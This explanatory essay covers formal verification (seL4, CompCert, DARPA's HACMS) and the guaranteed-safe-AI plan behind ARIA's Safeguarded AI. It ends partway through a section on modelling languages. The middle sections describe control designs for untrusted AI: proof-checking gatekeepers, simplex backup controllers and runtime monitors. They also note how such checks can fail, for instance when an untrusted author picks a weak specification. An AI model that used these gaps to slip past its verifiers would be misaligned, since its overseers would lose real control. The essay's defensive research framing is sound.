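# Formal-methods tools from provable-safety programmes such as ARIA's Safeguarded AI

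## Formal verification and what it had achieved by 2023

Several research programmes have set out to give mathematical guarantees about how AI systems behave. One is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). So far the programmes have produced tools but not the guarantees. The tools are languages for models and specifications, proof certificates, AI systems that write formal proofs, and verified software.

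All of these tools belong to the field of formal verification, which uses machine-checked mathematics to prove that a system meets a stated specification. Computer scientists have worked on such proofs since at least the 1960s. By 2023 they had a few large successes and knew fairly well how much work each had taken.

### One small program

Take a program that returns the absolute value of a whole number x:

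*if x < 0, return −x; otherwise return x.*

A specification is a precise statement, in a formal language, of what a system must or must not do. A first attempt here might be "the result is never negative". That is precise but too weak, because a program that always returned 0 would meet it. A better version, writing r for the result, is:

*for every whole number x: r ≥ 0, and either r = x or r = −x.*

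The proof has two cases. If x is below zero, the program returns −x, which is positive and is one of the two permitted values. If x is zero or more, the program returns x, which is not negative and is the other permitted value. Every whole number falls under one of these cases, so the program meets the specification. The proof covers infinitely many inputs, which testing cannot do.

A proof checker is a small trusted program that accepts a proof only if every step is valid. The user writes the proof in the checker's own language, with steps such as splitting into cases, applying a fact of arithmetic or substituting. The checker's core, called the kernel, compares each step with a short list of logical rules. If a proof about every number x omits the case where x is zero or more, the checker rejects it. Editors, search routines and other tools sit around the kernel, and a bug in one of them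 may waste the user's time but cannot cause an invalid proof to be accepted.

Nobody therefore needs to trust whoever found the proof. The kernel checks only the steps, so it treats a proof the same way whether it came from an expert, a lucky guesser or an AI system. This idea is older than its use with AI. In "proof-carrying code", a supplier ships a program with a proof that it is safe, and the customer runs a checker instead of trusting the supplier. ARIA's call for proposals on cybersecurity, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), relies on the same asymmetry, since AI can search for proofs while the kernel checks them. But somebody still has to read the specification. An untrusted author who also chose the specification could require only that the result is never negative, then supply a valid proof for a program that always returns 0.

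Four tools come up again and again in this field:

- Lean is a proof assistant (an editor in which a person builds a proof step by step with the machine's help) and also a programming language, which Leonardo de Moura began at Microsoft Research in 2013.
- Coq is an older proof assistant from France, whose developers renamed it Rocq in 2025.
- Dafny is a programming language in which the programmer writes specifications beside the code and an automatic solver looks for the proof.
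- Verus does much the same for programs in Rust, a language popular for operating systems and other low-level software.

The first two have small kernels. Dafny and Verus normally accept the solver's result without checking it, and the solver is a large program, so their users do less work but have to trust more code.

### What a proof leaves out

The proof about absolute values concerns whole numbers of any size. A computer that stores a number in 32 bits can hold values from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647. The negation of the lowest value does not fit, and on most processors it wraps round to itself, so the program returns a negative number. The proof contains no mistake. It assumed unlimited arithmetic, and the machine did not supply it. (A tester who tried a million random inputs would have about one chance in 4,300 of noticing.)

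The trusted base is everything that must be right for a proof to mean anything in practice: the checker, compiler, hardware, specification and assumptions. One worry about verification is that it merely moves trust from the program to the checking machinery, which may itself be long and hard to get right. The Computing Research Association's *The Surprising Security Benefits of End-to-End Formal Proofs* (2018) presents proof assistants as the general answer. They are a good answer for the checker, but they do nothing for the compiler, hardware, specification or assumptions, and the 32-bit computer's problems lay among these.

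A proof also guarantees nothing about properties the specification leaves out. The specification of the absolute-value program sets no time limit, so a version that took a week to answer would satisfy it. A version that published x on the internet would also satisfy it, because the specification does not require x to be kept secret.

### seL4

An operating system's kernel (unrelated to a proof checker's kernel) runs with unlimited access to the hardware, so a bug there can undo every protection built above it. A microkernel keeps this privileged part as small as possible. seL4 is a microkernel that a team at NICTA, an Australian research institute, designed for verification. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) reported in *seL4* what they believed to be the first proof of functional correctness for a complete, general-purpose kernel. The kernel has 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembler,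 the human-readable form of machine instructions.

The team described the kernel three times over. An abstract specification lays down what each request to the kernel does. An executable specification, which they generated from a prototype in the language Haskell, adds the data structures and algorithms. The C code is the third description and the one that runs. They then proved refinement, meaning that whatever a lower description can do, the one above it permits. The method is to define a relation R that holds between a concrete state s and the abstract state σ it stands for, and to show for every possible step that

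*if R(σ, s) holds and the code can go from s to s′, then the specification can go from σ to some σ′ for which R(σ′, s′) holds.*

If every step preserves the correspondence, so does every run, however long. One proof of this kind links the C code to the executable specification, and another links the executable specification to the abstract one. Together they link the C code to the abstract specification. The proof allows for any behaviour by user programs, so it covers malicious programs as well as buggy ones.

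Most of the labour went into invariants, which are statements that must stay true throughout, such as that every back link in a list points to the right neighbour. Proving an invariant takes a lot of work because the prover has to show that no operation in the kernel breaks it, including, in this example, operations that have nothing to do with the list. The team proved more than 150 invariants in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant comparable to Coq, and the whole proof came to 200,000 lines.

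The proof shows that, under the stated assumptions, the kernel never crashes, never follows a null pointer, and always returns from a call. Testing and student projects had found 16 defects in the C code before its verification began in earnest. Verification found another 144, many of them simple typing errors that could still crash the kernel or open a security hole. In one place the code compared a reply from the interrupt controller with the wrong "nothing here" value, although it used the right one elsewhere.

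In 2009 the kernel's fast route for passing messages between programs was not yet part of the verified code. It took 224 processor cycles, compared with 206 for a similar kernel with hand-written assembler. Klein, Andronick and colleagues report in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (2014) that the team found defects in corner cases when verifying this route. Fixing them raised the count to 259 cycles, and further tuning reduced it to 227.

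In 2009 the seL4 proof assumed that the compiler, assembly code, boot code, cache management, and hardware were correct. Later proofs extended the result to the compiled binary on one family of ARM processors, so the compiler no longer had to be trusted there. Other proofs showed that seL4 can stop one program from altering or reading another's data. The theorem about reading has the same kind of gap as the absolute-value program. None of the formal models include time, so the theorem gives almost no assurance against a program that infers a secret from how long operations take, as the team openly acknowledged.

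Klein and colleagues also anticipated and accepted the objection that such a proof only shows that the code has the same bugs as the specification. They replied that the abstract specification is a third of the size of the C code and uses simpler concepts, so mistakes in it are easier to see, and that the proof rules out whole classes of error such as buffer overflows. Their reply seems right for a kernel, but it depends on the specification being shorter and clearer than the code, which may not be true of other systems.

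### CompCert

A proof about C code is worth less if the compiler, which turns C into machine instructions, adds errors of its own. Xavier Leroy of the French institute INRIA built CompCert to close that gap, with Coq serving both as the programming language and as the proof assistant. Leroy, in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* (2009), gives the central theorem, which in words is:

*if the compiler turns source program S into machine code C, and S runs with behaviour B, and B is not a case of "going wrong", then C also runs with behaviour B.*

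Behaviour here means what an outsider can observe, namely whether the program stops and what it reads and writes as it runs. The theorem guarantees nothing about C if S goes wrong, for example by reading past the end of an array. As Leroy notes, a compiler that rejected every program would also satisfy the theorem, so ordinary testing is needed to check whether CompCert accepts the programs people want to compile.

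The compiler works in 14 passes through 8 intermediate languages. Each pass has its own proof, and the proofs compose. One hard step is fitting a program's many variables into the processor's few registers so that no two variables in use at the same time share a register. Doing this well is a version of the graph-colouring problem. In CompCert, an unverified routine proposes an answer. Leroy instead proved the correctness of a short checker, which looks for clashes and stops compilation if it finds any. As with proofs, checking an answer is easier than finding one, and this saved Leroy a good deal of work.

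Leroy counted 42,000 lines of Coq and about three person-years of work for the 2009 version of the CompCert compiler. About 14% of the lines define the compiler, 10% define the languages, and 76% are proof. The code CompCert produced ran 7% slower than code from GCC at its first level of optimisation, and 12% slower than at its second. Two years later, Leroy (2011), in *Verifying a compiler*, gave 50,000 lines and four person-years. ARIA's call gives roughly 100,000 lines and six person-years, without a source. The compiler's growth probably accounts for the difference. The 2009 version handled a large subset of C for one processor family, while the CompCert project now lists almost all of C on four.

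Four things remained to trust in 2009:

- the formal definitions of C and of the assembly language
- the unverified parser, assembler and linker at either end
- the software that turned the Coq development into a runnable compiler
- Coq itself

Of these worries, Leroy thought Coq was the least serious and the language definitions were the most delicate, since only expert reading and testing can show that a formal definition of C agrees with what programmers mean by C. Outside testing supported this general picture. John Regehr's group tested C compilers with randomly generated programs and had found 325 bugs by 2011. The bugs in CompCert were in its unverified front end and its model of the hardware, and six processor-years of testing found no error in the verified middle. Later studies of other verified systems found a similar pattern.

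### HACMS

A microkernel is only one part of an aircraft. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) from 2012 to 2017 to see whether formal methods could protect a whole vehicle from hackers. *The HACMS program* (2017) is an insider's account by Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, who all managed the programme. The air vehicles were an open-source quadcopter, which every researcher could study, and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter big enough to carry two pilots.

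DARPA hired professional penetration testers as a red team. Under the rules, they had complete knowledge of the design and all the source code but no physical access, because remote attacks are the ones that scale. They spent the first six weeks attacking the unmodified vehicles and broke into every one. They connected to the quadcopter in flight, told it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and flew the quadcopter themselves. They gained enough control of the helicopter that they could have crashed it or sent it anywhere.

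In the first phase, the engineers rewrote much of the quadcopter's software in Ivory, a small language whose programs cannot misuse memory. The new system had about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code. The team proved that the quadcopter was memory-safe, that it dropped every message that was malformed or lacked valid credentials, and that every valid message it received would eventually reach the motor controller. The red team spent six weeks trying to disrupt the new quadcopter by radio and failed.

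In the second phase, the quadcopter's mission computer now ran seL4 with two partitions. One held the security-critical code, including all communication with the ground. The other held Linux and a camera application, both unverified, because real vehicles always carry some software that nobody will rewrite. Boeing set up the helicopter in a similar way. This time the red team had administrator access inside the Linux partition from the start. It destroyed the camera application during one quadcopter flight, but in six weeks it never got out of the partition or affected how either vehicle flew. The helicopter's safety pilot noticed no difference in handling.

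In the last demonstration, in February 2017, the Little Bird flew near Mesa, Arizona, with a safety pilot aboard. During the flight it was under attack from rogue camera software and from a virus introduced on a USB stick during maintenance. The attack disabled some subsystems but did not affect the flight. By then the helicopter also carried a verified geofence, a monitor that overrides any command that would take the aircraft outside a set area.

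Much of the vehicle had not been proved correct. DARPA's page *high assurance cyber military systems* defined high assurance as "functionally correct and satisfying appropriate safety and security properties". The article *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (2018), by members of the seL4 team, describes how the helicopter fell short of that standard. The communication, cryptography and mission-management code, written in Ivory, was safe from crashes and memory errors, but nobody had proved it functionally correct. The network component was ordinary C. The proof that seL4 starts up in the intended configuration covered a model of the start-up program, not the program itself. Most important, the argument that all these parts together made the vehicle secure was informal. Radio jamming was out of scope, and the hardware was assumed to be correct.

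The first-phase result is weaker evidence that the proofs helped than it appears, because the original quadcopter had almost no security, and a competent team could have added authentication and a cleaner design without proving anything. The second-phase result is better evidence, because a hostile administrator on one side of a partition is a severe test, and the seL4 theorems are about the partition that held. Still, one red team working for six weeks at a time cannot show that no attack exists.

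### The cost of proof by hand

In its case for AI-written proofs, ARIA says that verifying seL4's 9,300 lines of code took about 27 person-years, or about 344 lines per person-year. At that rate, verifying a million lines would take about 2,900 person-years, and Linux has tens of millions. Fisher and colleagues cite a 2006 estimate of fewer than 5,000 formal-methods experts worldwide, so a million lines would have occupied more than half of them for a year.

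The original paper gives the 9,300 lines, as 8,700 of C and 600 of assembler, but not the 27 person-years. In it, Klein and colleagues reported 2.2 person-years for designing and writing the kernel and about 20 for the proof, or about 22 in total. The 27 probably comes from the 2014 paper, which recounts the effort as 22.7 person-years for the kernel and its correctness proof, 0.4 for the fast message route and 4.1 for the security proofs, a total of 27.2. This is a guess, because ARIA gives no source and a different selection from the same table also comes to 27. On either reading, the figure includes work beyond functional correctness.

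The line count errs in the other direction. Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics*, the seL4 group's own summary, puts the verified code at 7,500 lines, because the proof did not cover the assembler or 1,200 lines of start-up code. (The same page gives about 25 person-years for everything. Fisher and colleagues have 13, having set aside the nine that went into general-purpose tools.) The choice of what to count matters quite a lot:

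| What the count includes | Person-years | Lines | Lines per person-year | Person-years per million lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIA's figure | 27 | 9,300 | 344 | 2,900 |
| Kernel and correctness proof, 2009 | 22.2 | 9,300 | 419 | 2,390 |
| Correctness proof, verified lines only | 20 | 7,500 | 375 | 2,670 |
| The same, without general-purpose tools | 11 | 7,500 | 682 | 1,470 |
| Doing a new kernel and proof again (team's estimate) | 8 | 9,300 | 1,163 | 860 |

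ARIA's rate is therefore somewhat high but roughly right for a first attempt. A team that started with the existing tools might need about a third as much.

Extrapolating to a million lines is less reliable than the table suggests. If every operation must preserve every invariant, effort can grow faster than the code, and ARIA itself notes that proof effort has scaled poorly with system size. But CompCert took much less effort per line. The compiler proper is 14% of 42,000 lines, or about 5,900, and took three person-years. That is nearly 2,000 lines per person-year, almost six times ARIA's rate for seL4. Fisher and colleagues suggest two reasons. A compiler's correctness can be stated in one line, and a compiler divides naturally into separate passes, whereas a microkernel is hard to specify and its parts all depend on one another.

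Changing verified software requires further proof work. One simple new system call took the seL4 team a day to design and write, and less than a week to verify. Another new feature altered less than 5% of the code but broke assumptions throughout the kernel, and re-verification took about a person-year, 17% of the original proof effort. Software that its owners revise every week would repeatedly need re-verification on that scale.

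The 2014 paper puts the cost of seL4 at $362 a line. The rule of thumb for certification at the second-highest level of the Common Criteria, an international security standard, is $1,000 a line, and that certification gives less assurance. (The 2009 paper gave the rule of thumb as $10,000, which the team later called an embarrassing typo.) But seL4 was still prohibitively expensive compared with ordinary commercial software. HACMS got around this by verifying only the parts on which everything else depended.

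Writing seL4's abstract specification took only about four person-months, while the proofs specific to the kernel took eleven person-years. A checker can verify proofs, so a machine could in principle take over finding them without anyone having to trust the machine, but there is no equivalent check on whether a specification is right. A kernel's designers get to decide what correct behaviour is. Guaranteed safe AI, the approach that would check an AI system's outputs against a formal model of the world around it, needs specifications that cover people, machinery and weather, and the time spent on seL4's specification is no guide to how long those would take.

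## The plan for guaranteed safe AI, 2023–2024

The seL4 and CompCert teams had shown that people could prove a small, well-defined system correct with years of work. In 2023 and 2024 a group of researchers proposed having AI do most of that work, and using the proofs to control AI itself. They set out the idea in a manifesto by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, a longer paper with 17 authors, and the thesis with which ARIA launched Safeguarded AI. David Dalrymple, who wrote the thesis as ARIA's programme director, was also one of the paper's two lead authors, and Tegmark and Omohundro were among the other 15.

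### Code that carries its own proof

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, proposed that powerful AI should run only as proof-carrying code, on hardware that does not run anything else. Dangerous equipment, such as drones and DNA synthesisers, would also contain secure hardware that let it act only after checking a proof or a cryptographic signature.

Producing such code requires discovering an algorithm, specifying what the program must do, writing the program and proving that it meets the specification. Tegmark and Omohundro wanted AI to do all of this except the specification, which humans would write with AI's help. They expected most deployed programs not to be neural networks, because the insides of a network looked too messy to verify. A network would learn the task, and another tool would extract what it had learned as ordinary code. In a talk, *Provably Safe AI*,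 Tegmark described a toy example. His group's tool turned a network that had learned to add into a Python program, and the group proved in Dafny that the program adds any numbers correctly, including ones outside the training set.

The plan's proponents were optimistic about proofs because they treated proof as search. If there are 2ⁿ candidate proofs of length n, finding a proof of length 40 means searching about a trillion candidates. Splitting the problem into two lemmas with proofs of length 20 reduces that to about two million. An AI system that is good at guessing useful lemmas therefore greatly shortens the search.

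The paper's subtitle calls this "the only path to controllable AGI" (artificial general intelligence), a claim with weaker support. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that computers have finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, it can be violated, and a clever enough adversary will find a way. This is correct for a formal model of a finite machine, where one could in principle prove any true property by checking every state. But such a proof may be too long for anyone to find, so a system without a known proof may still be safe.

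### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) generalised the idea, defining a guaranteed safe AI system as one that comes with a quantitative guarantee built from a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes how the system's outputs would affect its surroundings. The specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier establishes how far the system meets the specification, according to the world model.

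Ordinary software verification mostly doesn't need a world model. The specification for the seL4 kernel, for example, covers only what the kernel does. A specification for a power-grid controller has to describe what happens to the grid, which depends on weather, demand and equipment failures as well as on the controller.

In slightly simplified notation:

- *m(s, a)* is the world model's answer when the AI takes action *a* in state *s*: a set of probability distributions over the next state and what the AI observes.
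- *ψ(π, m)* is a number between 0 and 1 that the specification assigns to the policy *π* (the AI's rule for choosing actions) in the world model *m*.
- The system qualifies if the verifier's value for *ψ(π, m)*, or its estimated range, falls within agreed limits.

The world model returns a set of distributions because engineers cannot assign a probability to every uncertainty. They may know that a switch fails once in 10,000 operations, but they have no such figure for what a pedestrian will do. The model can instead list a range of behaviours, and the verifier must check the specification against each of them. A wide range makes the model more trustworthy but may make safety impossible to prove. If the model allows pedestrians to do anything, for example, the verifier probably cannot prove that a moving car is safe.

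ARIA's first thesis, published in early 2024, gives an example of a specification. In words:

*the probability that someone is harmed when the AI controller acts, and would not have been harmed if it had done nothing, is below 1 in 10,000.*

The comparison with doing nothing excludes accidents the controller did not cause. It also does not count accidents prevented in the controller's favour, so a controller that saved a hundred people and killed another would count as unsafe on that occasion. Somebody still has to define "harmed" in terms of the model's states.

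Dalrymple and colleagues graded each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay hidden in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Trained black-box simulator | Panel of human judges | Ad hoc testing |
| 2 | Machine-learned generator of causal models, tested against human-made ones | Natural language, interpreted by a black-box AI | Standard set of tests |
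| 3 | Probabilistic causal models, fully audited by experts | Hand-written, for limited and fairly simple properties | Tests with randomised content |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound abstractions of physical law | Logic, with neural networks standing in for some human concepts | Automated search for failures, from outside |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | Parts written by AI, all audited by humans | The same search, using the system's internal states |
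| 6 | | Hand-written, for comprehensive properties | Sampling that would cover every input if it ran for ever |
| 7 | | Everything humans might want, in all contexts | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | The same, with a known bound on what remains uncovered |
| 9 | | | Sound upper bound on the probability of failure, including proof that it is zero |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for humans to check |

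The grades measure the value of success, not its likelihood. One system can combine levels, for example by using a strict model of its sensors and a looser one of the people around it. Strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or higher. seL4's proof would count as level 9, so verification of that strength was available for software before 2023. A high level in one component does not make up for a low level in another. A level 9 verifier with a level 1 world model would yield a rigorous proof about a simulator that nobody understands.

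### The gatekeeper

ARIA's thesis turned the three parts into a workflow. Balancing an electricity grid, one of its suggested applications, would go roughly like this:

1. Developers take a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general AI systems, and train several copies of it for different jobs.
2. Some copies, limited to about human level, help to write the world model. They question engineers, read scientific papers and fit measurements, and they propose small changes to a shared mathematical description of the grid.
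3. Another copy discusses risks and benefits with the people affected and drafts numerical limits, such as a maximum probability of a blackout.
4. Humans review every change to the model and the limits, and a version control system keeps the history.
5. A training process turns one more copy, which may be far above human level, into a controller that is simple enough to verify. Whenever the verifier finds a situation in which the controller breaks the specification, that situation goes back into the training data.
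6. A proof-search AI looks for a certificate that, for every starting condition C in an agreed family I, *the probability of an unsafe course of events is at most p%*.
7. A proof checker, itself formally verified, examines the certificate. If the certificate is valid and a body representing the people affected agrees, the operators deploy the controller.

Nobody has to trust the superhuman copy, because it reaches the grid only through the checker. The plan requires a workable way of describing the world. *Guaranteed-Safe AI*, an outside summary of the field, notes that, unlike several other safety proposals, the plan does not require anyone to extract an AI's hidden knowledge.

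A gatekeeper could also check each action while the system runs. In the design that ARIA cites for this, the black-box simplex architecture, a simple backup controller stands beside the advanced one. Before each action, the verifier must certify that the backup could still bring the system to safety afterwards. If the certificate fails or arrives too late, the backup takes over. The argument for safety is an induction:

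*the backup can recover from the starting state; if it can recover from the present state, the gatekeeper permits only actions after which it still can; so it can always recover.*

The advanced controller then needs no proof of its own, and the verifier has to check only a step or two ahead. The safety guarantee depends entirely on the backup and on the model that predicts what the backup can recover from.

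### The tools this required

The workflow needs about nine tools. Some of them can do useful work by themselves:

| Tool | What it needs before anyone can use it |
|---|---|
| Certificate formats and a proof checker | Any problem with a formal statement |
| AI that searches for proofs | A checker and a specification, which can be about software or mathematics alone |
| Verified software and tamper-resistant hardware | A specification, a checker and some assumptions about attackers |
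| Language for models and specifications | Nothing else; engineers can use it for ordinary modelling |
| Version control and review software for models | A modelling language |
| AI that drafts models and specifications | A language and competent human reviewers |
| Runtime monitor and backup controller | A model of the system, which can be rough |
| Training process for verifiable controllers | A world model, a specification and a verifier |
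| Process for agreeing on acceptable risk | As ARIA planned it, the finished guarantees |

Only the full set of components could produce a numerical guarantee about an AI system's effects on the physical world. A checker, a proof-search AI and a specification are enough for verified software, because its "world" is another machine.

The proposals included steps short of their most ambitious goals. Dalrymple and colleagues wrote that secure software, geofencing, remote kill switches and verified sensors might all be feasible even if their most ambitious proposals were not, and would still be worth having. Tegmark and Omohundro recommended starting with problems that are easy to specify, such as making it impossible to enter a computer without valid credentials, then moving on to cryptocurrencies, private messaging and critical infrastructure. In its thesis, ARIA named three demonstrations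 (the language and platform, the AI-built models and verifiable controllers, and a working deployment) and said that success with any of them would make the programme valuable.

ARIA's hope of persuading rival AI developers to use powerful AI only inside verified systems did depend on the full guarantee. Its thesis models this as a two-player game. If both players choose verified AI, each gets a payoff of 0.66. A player who switches to mainstream AI while the other stays gets 0.51. If both choose mainstream AI, each gets 0.28, and a player who switches to verified AI alone gets 0.08. Neither player gains by switching alone in either case, so two players using mainstream AI would still have to agree to move together. These figures assume a 50% chance of catastrophe with mainstream AI and 0.6% with verified AI, and the 0.6% has no basis unless the guarantee works.

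### ARIA's tracks and money

Safeguarded AI began with theory, platform, machine-learning and applications tracks. ARIA grouped the theory and platform tracks under one numbered "technical area" and later changed the numbers, so it is safer to refer to the tracks by name than by number.

The theory track would work out the mathematics of a common language for models, specifications and proofs. ARIA's initial list of formalisms to unify included differential equations, Markov processes (random processes whose next step depends only on the present state) and Petri nets (diagrams of tokens moving between places). The platform track would turn the theory into professional software, including version control, a proof checker and an interface for non-mathematicians. The machine-learning track covered the AI that writes models, searches for proofs and trains controllers, as well as the process for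 agreeing on risk. The applications track would fund two to four full teams to use these tools in real industries, after a larger number of small, part-time projects to find out what users needed. By the end, ARIA wanted a convincing demonstration in at least one narrow area where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds.

ARIA announced a total of £59 million. The thesis does not divide it between tracks but indicates their relative sizes. The machine-learning money was to go to "a major R&D effort within a single institution", preferably British and with outside co-funding. Theory researchers would get one or two projects each. One or two software organisations would start on the back end of the platform, with a much larger award to follow if they could settle the requirements. The early applications projects would get "a small amount". ARIA had planned to fund applications last,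 but moved them to second, after theory, when reviewers said it should learn about users' needs sooner.

The tracks also differed in who could use the results. Theory and platform work would be open source by default, partly so that rival developers could check each other's certificates. ARIA wanted to keep the machine-learning work secret because the same methods could help people misuse AI. Applications teams would own what they built. So if the machine-learning track failed, the public would still have the language and the checker. ARIA later cancelled parts of the plan, between November 2025 and May 2026.

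### Related efforts

Other groups took up parts of the same idea. The Beneficial AI Foundation, a non-profit associated with Tegmark, focused on having AI write code together with its proof. Atlas Computing planned tools that would infer formal specifications from old code and its tests, and interfaces to help people work with those specifications. Inferring specifications addresses a practical obstacle, since most existing software has no formal specification to verify it against.

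Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic work is more abstract. Kosoy wants a mathematical theory of learning agents strong enough to prove when an agent will be safe, so the intended product is theorems, not software. One part, infra-Bayesianism, represents uncertainty by sets of probability distributions, as the world models above do. ARIA's thesis notes that Kosoy and Alexander Appel had arrived at much the same structure as three computer scientists studying how to combine probability, unknown choices and non-terminating programs. ARIA made merging the two versions a question for the theory track.

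### Whether the world can be modelled well enough

Andrew Dickson made the fullest case against the plan in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). Dickson's basic objection is that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the world. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. This gave them good assurance against bugs, but it didn't cover the landing itself or a faulty transistor. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes roughly 20% of the failure risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from about 50% to about 40%.

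Dickson argues that the models do not exist for the threats that worry people most. In 2022 a leading simulation of a single, very simple cell covered 20 minutes of its life, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells and a virus may take years to cause harm. The data needed to start simulating a human body do not exist either. Google's map of a millionth of a human brain took years to make and fills 1.4 petabytes.

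Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the paper with Dalrymple, replied in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) that a model can be inexact as long as it is a *sound overapproximation*, meaning that it allows for everything that could really happen, and perhaps for much that could not. For example, a model can correctly bound a temperature below 50 degrees without predicting its exact value. Ammann also rejected the choice between certainty and mere estimates, because one can prove that a probability is at most 1%. This is a fair defence of Dalrymple and colleagues, who allow for probabilities throughout. It works less well for Tegmark and Omohundro, whom Dickson also criticised, because they mostly write of what is "provably impossible" and leave bounds on probability to a list of future research problems.

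A sound world model doesn't need complete data, but someone still has to show that it is sound. Ammann's example of a useful abstraction is Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot, whose designers approximated the contact between ball and rubber with three extra springs. The robot can beat most people, but Ammann says the approximation has no certified error bound, which a guarantee would need. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds argued more generally that a world model moves the problem instead of solving it. Replying to Ammann, Hatfield-Dodds called the idea that anyone could build useful sound overapproximations "risible", and the whole agenda "vaporware". Another commenter reasonably objected that the paper was less than a year old.

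A formula from Dalrymple and colleagues gives some idea of the burden. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the system provably stays safe for n steps in the model, then it stays safe in reality with probability at least

*(1 − ε)ⁿ.*

A controller that acts once a second takes 86,400 steps a day. If ε is one in a million, the formula guarantees a safe day with a probability of only about 92%. To reach 99.99%, the limit in ARIA's example, ε must be at most about one in 860 million. To show that by observation alone, with 95% confidence, one controller would have to run for about 82 years without a single error in the model. The authors criticised testing for the same weakness. Well-established physics, cautious models and many identical controllers would all reduce the observation needed, perhaps by enough for a grid, but it is hard to see what would do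 so for a model of human behaviour.

Ammann's other defence is a monitor that compares incoming data with the model's predictions and switches to a backup when they diverge. Hatfield-Dodds liked the monitor but said it would be pointless if one really had a guarantee. That seems wrong, because the guarantee holds only while the model is accurate, and the monitor checks whether it is. But the monitor has to detect the divergence in time, and the backup has to be safe in conditions that the model did not account for.

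Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the complaint that the world is too complex to model. They replied that an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably must live in a world that can be modelled accurately. This does little to answer the complaint, because the AI might have an accurate model that nobody can write down in a form humans can audit. A proof of safety must also cover every plan, while an attacker needs only one that works. They also replied that every approach to safety rests on assumptions, and that theirs at least makes them explicit. This is sound, but it does not show that a proof based on those assumptions is worth the effort, and Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time examining the threats directly.

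#### What to prove about DNA

Much of the argument concerned DNA synthesisers, and the parties were often discussing different specifications. Tegmark and Omohundro had written of AI that would refuse to produce biochemical designs unless they were "provably safe for humans". Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds took this literally and said, correctly, that such a proof is far beyond present biology.

Ammann proposed a narrower goal of proving that a virus cannot enter human cells. A verifier would compare every protein in the virus with every protein on the surface of human cells, and would model each pair within a patch of membrane 100 nanometres in radius. Ammann acknowledged that this would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies. It would also miss toxins and crop diseases, and it needs sound predictions of how proteins bind. Ammann agreed that the full scheme is too hard for now.

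Omohundro, commenting on Ammann's reply, said the intention had only ever been a machine that makes nothing outside a list approved by a biosafety board. Engineers could verify this with existing methods if they also secured the hardware, because the software only has to compare strings of letters. This would be a worthwhile guarantee about who can make what, but the proof would not cover the biology, which would be left to the board.

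#### Objections of principle

Omohundro also argued, in the discussion under *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, that physics already has complete laws for everything in ordinary life, and that engineers can design systems to be verifiable instead of trying to verify whatever exists. The second point is strong, and seL4 is an example of such a system. Another commenter replied to the first point that nobody can derive how water freezes under pressure from quantum field theory without looking at experiments along the way. World models at level 4, which need a proved chain from physical law upwards, are therefore a long way off even for fairly simple materials.

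A third participant in that discussion thought a program could carry a proof of its own security, but not a proof that it harms nothing else. The second proof would have to rule out, for instance, a series of innocent-looking requests that triggers an unknown bug in somebody else's database. This limits the plan even where only software is involved.

Other critics say the goal is impossible in principle. Young, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, reports that when a system must check the meaning of its own behaviour, even simplified versions of the problem are NP-complete, meaning no known method solves every case efficiently. But solvers handle many NP-complete problems in practice, and designers can avoid the hard cases. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes Ben Goertzel's worry that a proof may become irrelevant "when physics next gets revised".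 For a power grid, that seems a more remote danger than a wrong figure for demand.

Dickson also raised two practical objections. The first was that AI would help with proofs but, until it was dangerously capable, not with models and specifications. AI has since become very good at proofs, as Dickson had allowed it might, so the remaining disagreement is about models and specifications. The second was that a buyer cannot tell whether a physical machine is the one described in the proof. Ammann suggested cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware. These can tie a certificate to a particular piece of software, but someone still has to inspect the factory where the machine is made.

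#### Which tools the objections affect

By early 2025 the two sides disagreed less than they sounded like they did. Ammann said the approach suits areas with solid science and no chaotic dynamics, but not chatbots. ARIA had set similar conditions for its applications, although its list of candidates included weather prediction, a standard example of a chaotic system.

The argument from the physical world is therefore strong against guarantees that involve human bodies, minds or societies, and against any gatekeeper that depends on such guarantees. It has some force against certificates for engineered systems such as grids, where the model's errors may be small but somebody has to bound them. It matters less for a modelling language, since engineers already use models they know are imperfect. It hardly affects proof checkers and proof-search AI, and it affects verified software mainly through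 the hardware it runs on and the people who use it. Dickson expected code verification to remain worthwhile for systems that run power plants and water treatment, and proofs about approximate models to help make cars and drones safer. Hatfield-Dodds also welcomed AI-built verified software, but not as a substitute for work on AI safety.

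## Languages for models and specifications, 2024–2026

ARIA began Safeguarded AI with the theory track because most of the plan depended on a common language for describing systems. A single blackout can involve parts of an electricity grid that engineers would describe in four different formalisms. They describe the grid's frequency with differential equations, which give the rate at which a quantity changes. They can describe demand with a Markov process and the queue for a repair crew with a Petri net. A circuit breaker that trips when the current gets too high suits a hybrid automaton, a machine that switches between modes and follows a different differential equation in each. Each formalism has its own software and methods of proof, and engineers cannot normally carry a proof from one to another.

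In April 2024 ARIA invited researchers to work on a language for writing and combining such models, along with specifications, proof certificates and neural networks of about 100 million parameters. Applicants did not need a complete plan or familiarity with every concept on ARIA's list. ARIA thought part of the problem was that modelling researchers had split into groups that did not know each other's ideas.

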